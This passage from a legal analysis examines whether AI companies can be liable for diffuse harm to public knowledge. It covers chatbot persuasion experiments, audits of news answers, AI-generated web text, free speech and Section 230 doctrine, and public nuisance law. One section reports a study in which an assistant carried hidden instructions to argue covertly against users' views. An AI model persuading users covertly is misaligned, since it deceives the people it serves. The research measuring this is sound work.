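The example's 3 points are realistic for a conversation meant to persuade. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, David Rand and colleagues recruited 2,306 US citizens before the 2024 presidential election and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (summarised in Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Participants rated their preference from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her, and opposition supporters in similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved by up to ten, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025), an AFP report.

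A person who moves four points on that scale, from 10 to 14, still votes the same way, so a four-point shift does not mean that 4 percent of votes changed. Changes in voting intention are a closer measure of the effect on votes. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, about one participant in 25 in the United States and one in ten in Canada and Poland reported such a change. A third of the American effect remained a month later. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, Rand called the American shift "not a huge effect", though larger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

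*Science* published a larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the same day. The researchers had British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models and collected almost 77,000 responses. They compared people whom a model had tried to persuade with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved agreement by about 9 points out of 100. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move it by about 16. In a follow-up, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after a month.

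Their results on accuracy would matter a great deal in a lawsuit. The more factual claims a model made, the more it persuaded, and the methods that raised persuasion tended to lower accuracy. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate. But inaccuracy does not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it was no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. If the law covers only false statements, a claimant must prove how much of the shift those statements caused, and the best available evidence is that true claims would have worked about as well.

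Proof that AI changed people's opinions is also not proof that it changed what they did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 14,779 British adults talked with leading models that urged some of them to sign a real petition, using their own names and email addresses. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. A court could infer that a short conversation can get people to act, but that a measured change of opinion is poor evidence of how many people acted on it. Signing a petition takes a minute and voting takes more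 effort, so the effect on voting could be much smaller.

In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested an assistant that people used for their own purposes. They built the assistant, and 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening. The rest used the unmodified assistant, and some of that group had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

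Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These are equivalent to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points in a vote on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month. The covert version raised the subject in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people assigned to it never encountered the argument, even though the researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week and added features that steered them towards economic topics. People who encountered the argument more often were no more persuaded. Participants also rated the covert version as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

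If the assistant in the worked example had this covert effect, it would have moved an estimated 1,000 votes in the intended direction, with a 95 percent interval from 1,600 in the opposite direction to 3,700 in the intended one. Candidate B, who needs more than 2,000, would probably lose her case. The study tested only one policy and one restrained set of instructions, so it does not prove that covert persuasion is harmless, and the researchers note that an effect of this size could matter in a close election. They expect smaller effects on more polarised issues, and they cite Anthropic's figures that in late September 2026 only 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. The experiments resemble the wrong-answers case even less, because nobody instructed that assistant to persuade anyone.

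A campaign that used chatbots would also ask what it would have done without them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) is evidence that a skilled human canvasser would have persuaded fewer people in the same kind of conversation. The gap is smaller when costs are counted. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with chatbots and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. A campaign with $100,000 would persuade roughly 1,350 to 2,080 voters with chatbots and 1,000 without them. If it would otherwise have spent the money on traditional methods, the AI accounts for only about 350 to 1,080 of the voters persuaded.

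A court cannot presume that talking to a chatbot leaves people worse informed. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) shows that AI can increase belief in conspiracy theories, but Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which AI conversations reduced it by 0.45 standard deviations on average. The effect depends on the arguments the system produces, so a claimant needs evidence about the defendant's product.

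### Audits of news answers

The largest audit of chatbots' answers about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages. They found a significant problem in 45 percent of answers, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31 percent of answers, and 20 percent had major inaccuracies such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

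A claimant could use the audit as evidence that the assistants were unreliable in 2025, and perhaps that their makers knew this once the results were public. The 45 percent figure is not a rate of falsehood, because it includes accurate answers with bad citations. The companies would also argue that the judges' employers compete with chatbots for audiences. Another weakness is the audit's age. Its results were better than those of an earlier BBC study, although the EBU's report warns that the two are not directly comparable. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) reports that the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026. Companies replace their models every few months, so a claimant needs a test of the version in use when the harm occurred.

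An error rate also does not show what people would have read instead. In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots were more likely to challenge the false claims (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The test was small and did not cover voting rules, but a company could fairly argue from it that a chatbot user might have been worse informed by a search engine. Chatbots can also get their facts right and still fail on context and judgement, according to *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026), so an answer may be flawed without containing a false statement, as an incomplete list of candidates would be.

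Audits do not measure belief either. An Ofcom survey found that one in five Britons now uses AI to get news (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*), so many people probably see wrong answers, but how many believe and act on them is unknown. An individual can sometimes offer better evidence than the group. A voter who saved the conversation in which an assistant gave her the wrong registration deadline, and who tried to register on that date, has direct evidence of specific causation.

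### Generated text in shared sources

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimate of how much text on the web is AI-generated. The study sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to August 2026 and ran software that detects machine-written text. It used pages from before 2022, when almost no text came from language models, to estimate how often the software wrongly flags human writing. After this correction, about 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share was 27.5 percent on the least connected sites and 11.6 percent on the most central ones, a group that includes Wikimedia. A court could rely on the trend because the early pages provide a good baseline. But the study did not measure whether the text was true, and it counted human-written articles that a model had polished.

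The evidence for Wikipedia is thinner. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites a 2024 analysis which found that over 5 percent of new English articles were probably AI-generated, and *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) adds that such articles are often of lower quality or biased. The figure covers only new articles, which editors had not finished checking. In the scientific literature, AI use can be shown without statistics in a few cases. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* describes two published papers, both since removed, that still contained traces of a chatbot's text, including an apology for being an AI language model. Most papers contain no such traces, so researchers such as Crotty and Kothari (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, must again rely on detectors.

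Researchers have linked AI-generated text to errors on a large scale only in newspapers. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) covers 186,000 articles from 1,500 newspapers and finds AI-generated text in about 9 percent. The flagged articles were 8.2 times as likely to contain invented claims as articles that appeared to be human-written. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 88 percent of the flagged articles with invented claims would not have had them without AI, which easily meets the more-likely-than-not test. But the groups probably differed in other ways, because AI use was more common at small local newspapers, which may also check facts less. Even a perfect comparison would show only that AI caused the errors, and the claimant would still have to prove how those errors affected readers.

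### The missing baseline

Proving that AI damaged shared knowledge requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without AI, but nobody measured the state of shared knowledge beforehand. Some language editions of Wikipedia were full of automated text long before chatbots. *Machines in the Margins* (2025) reports that software generated over half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions, and that one user generated more than a million in Egyptian Arabic. A claimant who counted all machine-written text there as recent damage would greatly overstate the harm. Trust in news, a broader measure, fell to 37 percent in 2026, its lowest level since 2015, while the use of chatbots for news grew, according to the Reuters Institute figures that Advanced Television reports. But too many other things changed in those years for a court to blame the chatbots.

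A company's records could supply part of the baseline. Velez and colleagues replayed conversations from before their experiment through the assistant with its hidden instructions and counted how often it would have raised basic income. In the wrong-answers case, a court could similarly order the company to rerun its users' logged questions through a corrected model, several times each because the answers vary. This would give a fair estimate of how many people received a wrong answer because of the fault. To learn what those people then believed or did, researchers would need a comparison group that never used the faulty version. They would have to set it up before the campaign, because afterwards they could not separate the assistant's effect from everything else voters had heard.

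## Free speech protection and platform immunity

Public knowledge suffers when people read or hear something and believe it, so a penalty for that harm is usually a penalty for speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to impose such penalties. A town that sues over factory smoke or lead paint does not face this problem, because smoke and paint carry no message. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), courts have applied the First Amendment to private lawsuits as well, because a judge who awards damages is using the state's power. Online services can also invoke Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that shields them from liability as publishers of other people's content. Either defence can defeat a claimant who has standing and good proof of causation.

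### How much false speech the Constitution protects

In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had falsely told a public meeting in 2007 that he had won the Medal of Honor. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, refused to recognise a general exception to free speech protection for false statements. He suggested that the government instead publish a database of medal winners so that anyone could check a claim. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, agreed with the result on narrower grounds. He noted that laws against lying usually cover only lies that are likely to do specific harm, often to identifiable victims, and that this law had no such limit.

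The government can still punish fraud, defamation and deceptive advertising, but each requires something that a falsehood told to the whole public usually lacks. Fraud requires that somebody relied on the lie and lost something as a result. Defamation must damage a particular person's reputation, and a public figure must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. Advertising law covers speech that promotes a sale, such as a company's claims about its assistant's accuracy, but not an outdated voter registration deadline that the assistant gives to a free user.

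*Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses conservative activist Robby Starbuck's lawsuit against Google over allegedly defamatory statements that its AI tools generated. His evidence of actual malice includes what the chatbot allegedly revealed about Google. This novel theory might succeed, but only because the allegedly defamatory statements were about a named person.

It is also hard to hold publishers liable for careless errors. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. An AI company is in a weaker legal position than Putnam because Putnam had neither written nor edited the book. But American courts have also generally refused to hold newspapers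 liable to readers for careless errors in their own reporting. Bambauer, in *Negligent AI Speech*, points out that online misinformation used to come from millions of scattered speakers, while much AI misinformation will come from a few wealthy companies. She concludes that existing rules on duty could be too broad, too narrow or both, depending on the analogies that judges choose.

A law that singles out speech because of its subject or message normally faces strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and most laws fail this test. Lies about voting procedure are the most promising target for a legislature, because the Supreme Court said in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. This fits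 the fake-call case well, but it does not clearly reach the wrong-answers case, because the company does not intend to mislead anyone.

### California's election-deepfake laws

In July 2024, Christopher Kohls posted a spoof campaign video, labelled as parody, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her a "diversity hire". According to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video and signed two laws that September. AB 2839 applied to people who distributed deceptive election content, and AB 2655 required large platforms to police it. Kohls sued, and others joined him, including the satirical site the Babylon Bee and Elon Musk's X Corp. In August 2025, Judge John Mendez ruled against both laws on different grounds.

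AB 2839 covered realistic digital fakes that showed a candidate saying or doing something she did not say or do, if they were likely to harm her reputation or her chances of winning. It also covered fakes about election officials, ballots and voting machines that could falsely undermine confidence in an election result. Anyone who received such a fake could sue.

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that this law violated the First Amendment. The court accepted that political deepfakes endanger elections, citing research and the New Hampshire robocalls, and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. But it found that the law discriminated by viewpoint because it punished deepfakes that hurt a candidate and allowed those that flattered one. The law did not qualify as a fraud law because it required neither reliance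 nor actual injury. It went beyond defamation because it covered speech merely likely to do harm, including harm to a candidate's "electoral prospects".

Mendez considered the range of possible plaintiffs the most significant departure from those traditional exceptions, because AB 2839 let almost anyone act as a "censorship czar". This is a serious problem for remedies for diffuse harm, because California's legislature had let every recipient sue to deal with the lack of an individual victim, and Mendez treated that broad right to sue as a constitutional defect.

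Mendez also suggested narrower laws. California could cover only false speech that actually causes voter interference, or only demonstrably false statements about the time, place or manner of voting. It could allow only candidates harmed by the speech to sue. It could also rely on fact-checking and public education. The state's expert testified that deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counteract. Mendez was more persuaded by the challengers' evidence that Community Notes, the user-written corrections on X, and X's chatbot Grok already flag misinformation. These tools may help against a fake video on X, but they do little when the chatbot itself is wrong.

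The law allowed parody if it carried a disclaimer, but the required text could fill the whole screen. Mendez held that forcing satirists to add it was unconstitutional too, and wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He also found the law too vague.

A federal court struck down AB 2655 for a different reason. The law required large platforms to block certain deceptive content about candidates, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) holds that Section 230 overrides it. California appealed in September 2025 and, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*, asked the Ninth Circuit in January 2026 to reinstate the law. The challengers answered in March that the state had not shown that such content had deceived a single voter. The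 Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled on the appeal.

Federal judges have since ruled against similar laws in Hawaii (The Washington Times, 2026) and Montana (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*). Minnesota's ban remained in force after a February 2026 appeal, which the challenger lost because she had waited 16 months to seek an injunction (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026). That decision leaves open whether the ban is constitutional.

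### Whether AI output is speech, and whose

Kohls made his video himself and used AI as a tool, so nobody doubted that it was his speech. A chatbot's answer is different because no person composes it. If the First Amendment did not cover such answers, legislatures could regulate them almost as freely as they regulate car brakes.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando left open whether a chatbot's output is speech. Megan Garcia's teenage son had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, and she sued its developer. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) explains that the company compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court treats as protected speech. Conway let most of the suit continue because she was "not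 prepared to hold that the Character A.I. LLM's output is speech" at that stage, but she accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

The chatbot is the least plausible holder of free speech rights. Garcia's lawyers cited a 1980s case in which a court refused to consider whether a talking cat had such rights, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. The serious candidates are the company and its users. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that both have these rights. Barthold agrees in *AI and the First Amendment* (2026), relying mainly on users' rights. He cites *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive foreign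 propaganda without having to ask the post office for it. He also argues that companies make editorial decisions when they choose training data and build filters.

Opponents reply that nobody is communicating when a language model produces text. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* draws on a 2021 article by Emily Bender and colleagues, which describes a language model as a system that assembles likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) reaches a similar legal conclusion. The lack of an intended message is a good reason to doubt that an answer is the company's own speech. It is a weaker reply to the users' rights argument, because *Lamont* protected readers whether or not the foreign sender had any rights. Still, a person wrote the propaganda in *Lamont*, and the Court has never decided whether the right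 to receive speech extends to text that nobody wrote.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) gives AI companies some support for claiming free speech protection. Texas and Florida had restricted how large social media platforms could moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the full range of each law's applications, but the majority also said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett asked whether this would hold if a platform left those choices to an AI model. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* describes how *Moody* led the Ninth Circuit to refuse to block limits on feeds, because the industry group had not shown how each company's feed worked and what it expressed. An AI company might similarly have to show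 that a disputed answer reflects a choice it made. That would be hard to show for an answer that gives an outdated deadline, though the company could argue that newspapers are protected even when they print errors they did not choose.

The question was still open in late 2026. In July, Columbia Journalism Review found no definitive ruling. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University was contesting OpenAI's First Amendment defence. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack.

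Requiring companies to publish facts can raise a First Amendment problem. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made platforms report how they handled categories such as hate speech. A company could cite that decision to challenge a law requiring it to publish how often its assistant gets voting questions wrong. The state would reply that an error rate is a fact about a product, not an opinion about controversial speech. A district judge declined to block a comparable California law that requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the developer xAI has appealed.

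### How Section 230 works

In 1995, a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable as a publisher for a user's accusation of fraud against a brokerage, partly because Prodigy screened its users' messages. A service that screened nothing would have been safer. Congress removed this incentive the next year. Section 230 forbids treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider", and it overrides inconsistent state laws. A company that relies on it must show three things, which Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026) sets out:

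- It provides or uses an interactive computer service, such as a website.
- The claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the information.
- Somebody else provided that information.

Suppose an anonymous user pastes a false AI-generated paragraph into Wikipedia, and a reader sues the foundation that hosts it. The foundation meets all three conditions for immunity, so the claim fails, though the user is not immune.

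The third condition is limited because the statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit denied protection to a website that required users to state their sex and whether they had children, and matched them accordingly. The court held that a service loses its immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful.

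### Design, recommendations and generated text

Some plaintiffs avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), three young men died in a high-speed car crash after one of them opened a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. Their parents alleged that Snap knew users believed it would reward them for exceeding 100 miles per hour. The Ninth Circuit let the suit continue because the parents were suing Snap as the designer of a dangerous product, and their claim did not depend on anything another user had posted.

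Recommendations are harder to classify because the company designs the algorithm but not the posts it recommends. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a ten-year-old girl had died imitating a video of people choking themselves that TikTok recommended to her. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia reasoned from *Moody* that if a platform's selection is its own expression, it is not information provided by somebody else, so Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations. Other courts disagree, including the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, which held in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025) that Section 230 covers recommendation algorithms.

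In April 2026, the highest court of Massachusetts let the state sue Meta over Instagram features that allegedly addict children. The court held, as Crowell & Moring explains, that Section 230 blocks only claims that would make a company liable for publishing someone else's content. New Mexico's public nuisance suit against Meta also went ahead despite a Section 230 defence.

Section 230 covers AI-generated text less easily because the company's own system produces the words. Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote the statute as a congressman, agrees that it does not cover AI output. Two rulings by Judge Richard Seeborg on March 24, 2026 show how a court can distinguish producing content from spreading it. Both concerned Facebook advertisements that lured people into buying Chinese penny stocks, whose promoters then sold their own shares. In *Bouck v. Meta*,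 the victims alleged that Meta's AI advertising tool had generated images and written some of the false text, and Seeborg refused to apply Section 230. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and he dismissed their claim.

The *Bouck* plaintiffs lost anyway in June. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Eric Goldman's blog, 2026) explains that their argument that Meta helped write the false statements turned their claim into one about lies in a sale of securities, and federal law bars state-law class actions of that kind. The post suggests that, under the March ruling, Section 230 may still cover verbatim copies of other people's material but not new text from a model. An assistant might then keep its immunity if it quoted an outdated county web page, but would lose it if it paraphrased the page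 and changed the date. *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (Munger, Tolles & Olson, 2026) also finds that courts are increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least early in a case.

An AI company that calls an answer its own speech strengthens its First Amendment defence but weakens its Section 230 defence, which depends on somebody else having provided the information. A claimant in the wrong-answers case therefore has a good chance of getting past Section 230. The First Amendment is the larger obstacle, even if she frames her case as defective design. The speed filter in *Lemmon* was dangerous because it encouraged fast driving, whereas a wrong deadline does harm only when a voter believes it. In the flooded-source case, Section 230 protects the host, and the AI companies would argue that unrelated users chose to publish what their models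 produced.

### Limits on expression under the European Convention

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, protects the right to receive and impart information. Unlike the First Amendment, it lists reasons for restricting that right, including the rights of others. A restriction must have a basis in law, pursue one of the listed aims and be necessary in a democratic society, meaning that it meets a pressing social need and is proportionate. The European Court of Human Rights allows national authorities some latitude in judging whether a restriction is necessary.

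The European Court of Human Rights has accepted speech restrictions that protect democratic debate even when no individual victim can be identified. In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), it upheld a ban on paid political advertising on television and radio by nine votes to eight. The British government feared that wealthy groups would distort public debate, and it did not have to show that an advertisement had misled any particular voter. An American court would very probably strike down such a ban as a restriction on political speech.

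The Convention still protects some false speech. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), a lawyer had given colleagues copies of a forged newspaper reporting that the president, who was seeking re-election, had died. A Ukrainian court gave him a suspended five-year sentence, which the European Court found disproportionate. Article 10 therefore leaves room for a narrow law on false voting information but does not permit penalties for every falsehood. It limits what governments may do and does not itself give anyone a claim against an AI company.

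Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check them. They argue that a company should be as responsible for its AI's errors as for those of human writers. In the United States, that principle would help people whom a summary defames, but it would do less for misled readers, because human writers are seldom liable to them for careless mistakes.

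### The protections as shared goods

Free debate is a collective good, and a government with power over AI answers could damage it more than inaccurate chatbots do. Barthold imagines a hostile administration ordering models to avoid subjects such as Gaza or slavery. The free speech organisation FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) similarly argues for protecting AI as a tool for finding information and creating knowledge. Section 230 also protects shared goods, since a volunteer encyclopedia could not operate if its host had to defend every disputed sentence in court. When the Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2026 that Meta could not immediately appeal a decision denying it immunity, EFF's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) warned that all services hosting users' speech would face longer and costlier lawsuits.

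Critics argue that the present rules leave some shared goods unprotected. American law usually relies on more speech to correct a lie, which works when other people can see the lie and have time to respond. Anyone could have checked Alvarez's claim to a medal, but when a chatbot gives a wrong deadline in a private conversation, no rival or journalist can correct it. A robocall the night before an election leaves almost no time for a reply.

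This argument is strongest for facts about voting procedure. An official source can settle when registration closes, so a court can enforce a rule against false dates without judging anyone's politics. A government that could punish false political claims, by contrast, would often be judging its own critics. The flooded-source case falls between the two. Many errors in an encyclopedia are easy to check, but a law against adding them would apply to thousands of people who made honest mistakes, and might drive away the volunteers who correct errors.

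## Public nuisance and its extension to products

Public nuisance is a claim against someone who unreasonably interferes with a right the whole community shares, such as the right to use a public road. A government usually brings the claim, so it does not have to find a badly injured individual. The usual remedy is abatement, a court order to end the harm, which sometimes includes paying for the clean-up. Both features suit damage to a collective good. Since the 1990s, American states and cities have also used the claim against companies that sold tobacco, guns, lead paint and opioids. These governments have won billions of dollars in settlements but have often lost in court, and judges still disagree about whether the claim covers products.

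### Origins

Leslie Kendrick, in *The Perils and Promise of Public Nuisance* (2023), traces public nuisance to medieval England, where the Crown used it to clear obstructions from roads and rivers. By the mid-1300s it also covered smoke from a lime pit that bothered a whole town. It was then a minor crime, and judges decided case by case what counted. In 1769, the jurist William Blackstone's list of public nuisances included pigs kept in towns, lotteries, fireworks, and eavesdroppers who turned what they overheard into "slanderous and mischievous tales". In the nineteenth century, civil suits largely replaced prosecutions, partly because a polluting company was easier to sue than to prosecute.

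### What the claimant must prove

The standard American definition of public nuisance is "an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public". It comes from section 821B (1979) of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors.

The Restatement explains a common right with the example of a polluted river. Pollution that stops fifty landowners from using the water on their land is not a public nuisance merely because it affects many people. Each landowner has lost a private right that came with the property and can sue over it. If the pollution kills the fish in a navigable river, where anyone may fish, the whole community has lost a right and the pollution is a public nuisance. The Restatement adds that a common right is collective, unlike each person's right not to be assaulted, defamed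 or defrauded. Smuha draws a very similar distinction between societal harm and the total of individual harms.

The interference must also be unreasonable. Under the Restatement, it can be unreasonable because it significantly affects public health, safety, peace, comfort or convenience, because a statute or regulation forbids the conduct, or because the effect is lasting and the defendant has reason to know it is serious. If the conduct is lawful, a court may weigh the harm against the conduct's usefulness and the difficulty of avoiding the harm.

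The defendant must have caused the nuisance or contributed to it, but states apply this requirement differently. Rhode Island's highest court requires the defendant to have controlled the harmful thing when it did the damage, and a manufacturer rarely controls a product after selling it. California's courts require only that the defendant created the nuisance or helped to create it.

Finally, abatement requires a nuisance that still exists. A court can order someone who dumped rubble on a road to clear it away, but it cannot abate a parade that blocked the road last year.

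### Who may bring the claim

A state's attorney general and many city and county governments can sue on the public's behalf. A private person who wants damages must show a special injury, one that differs in kind from everyone else's. For example, a rider who falls into a trench across a road and breaks a leg has a special injury, but a driver who has to detour around the trench ten times a day does not, because that harm differs from other drivers' only in degree. *Modernizing Public Nuisance* (2001) traces the rule to an English case of 1535 and argues that later lawyers misread the case, because the passage behind the rule was only a comment on a hypothetical situation.

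American courts still apply the rule. In *Eastern Maine Medical Center v. Walgreen* (2025), Maine's highest court dismissed a claim by nonprofit hospitals against companies that marketed and distributed opioids, because the hospitals' injuries were not distinct enough from the public's. A charity that spends staff time correcting a chatbot's voting information could fail for the same reason, even if the money it spent gave it standing under another law.

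Some states let citizens sue without a special injury. Section 30-8-8 of the New Mexico Statutes, *Abatement of a public nuisance* (2024), allows any public officer or private citizen to sue in the state's name. A losing defendant must pay a reasonable fee for the citizen's lawyer, which makes it easier to sue over a small loss. The citizen can obtain abatement but not damages. In principle, a New Mexico resident could sue over a chatbot's false voting deadlines without having used the chatbot.

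She would still have to fit the state's definition. Under *Public nuisance* (2024), section 30-8-1 of the same statutes, the defendant must act knowingly and without lawful authority. The conduct must affect a considerable number of people and either injure public health, safety, morals or welfare, or interfere with public rights. Proving that the company acted knowingly would be a serious difficulty in the wrong-answers case, at least until someone told it about the errors. New Mexico's courts have also limited citizen suits. In 1973 the state's Supreme Court held that a lower court should have dismissed a nuisance suit over a power plant's emissions because an environmental agency was entitled to consider the matter first. In 1957 it held that an injunction against a "lewd" film would amount to censorship.

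### Lead paint

Rhode Island was the first state to persuade a jury that lead paint was a public nuisance, but its highest court overturned the verdict in 2008. The court held that a child's right not to be poisoned at home belongs to the child and is not a right common to the public. It also held that the defendants no longer controlled the paint when it harmed children. New Jersey's highest court had rejected similar claims the year before.

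The governments' main victory is the California Court of Appeal's decision in *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company* (2017). Ten California cities and counties sued over lead paint inside homes, which crumbles into dust and causes irreversible brain damage in children. The trial judge ordered Sherwin-Williams, NL Industries and ConAgra, which had taken over the liabilities of the paint maker Fuller, to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to make the homes safe.

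The companies argued on appeal that the judge had only added up private injuries in private houses. The court answered that the community has a collective interest in the safety of children's homes. It compared housing to water and electricity, calling it "an essential community resource", because most of the public lives in it. This reasoning comes close to treating a private right as a public one whenever nearly everyone holds it, which Rhode Island's court had refused to do.

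The court was stricter about the companies' conduct. It required proof that they had promoted lead paint for indoor use while actually knowing of the danger. Making a dangerous product or failing to warn about it was not enough, nor was proof that they should have known. But the judge could infer actual knowledge from what leading firms in the industry must have known. In 1900, Sherwin-Williams's internal magazine had called white lead "a deadly cumulative poison". In the 1930s, a trade association told its members, including all three companies, about poisoned children and also ran advertising campaigns for lead paint.

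To prove causation, the cities and counties had to show that the companies' promotion had been a substantial factor in the use of lead paint indoors, but not whose paint was on which wall. None of the companies could show how to divide the harm, so each was liable for the whole sum. But the court found no evidence that advertising before 1951 had affected houses built later, so it removed those houses from the order and told the trial judge to recalculate the fund.

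The companies also called the fund a disguised award of damages. The court disagreed because damages compensate for past harm, and this money could pay only for future repairs. The governments could not use it to recover past spending, and any money left after four years would go back to the companies. The California Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in February 2018, according to an update to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Historic court decision on lead-based paint in California court of appeals* (2017). The trial judge then cut the fund to about $409 million, and in 2019 the companies settled for $305 million.

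### Opioids

Every state has sued opioid manufacturers or distributors, and Kendrick counts more than 3,000 opioid lawsuits. In the first to reach trial, an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million in 2019. Two other manufacturers, Purdue Pharma and Teva, had already settled similar claims with the state for $270 million and $85 million. Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned the judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021. It held that for a century the state's courts had limited public nuisance to crimes that were themselves nuisances, physical injury to property, and activities that made property uninhabitable.

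Two Ohio counties won about $650 million from the pharmacy chains CVS, Walgreens and Walmart in federal court, but the Ohio Supreme Court ruled in December 2024 that the state's product liability statute had abolished public nuisance claims over the sale of products. The ruling depended on the wording of that statute, so it has little bearing on states without one.

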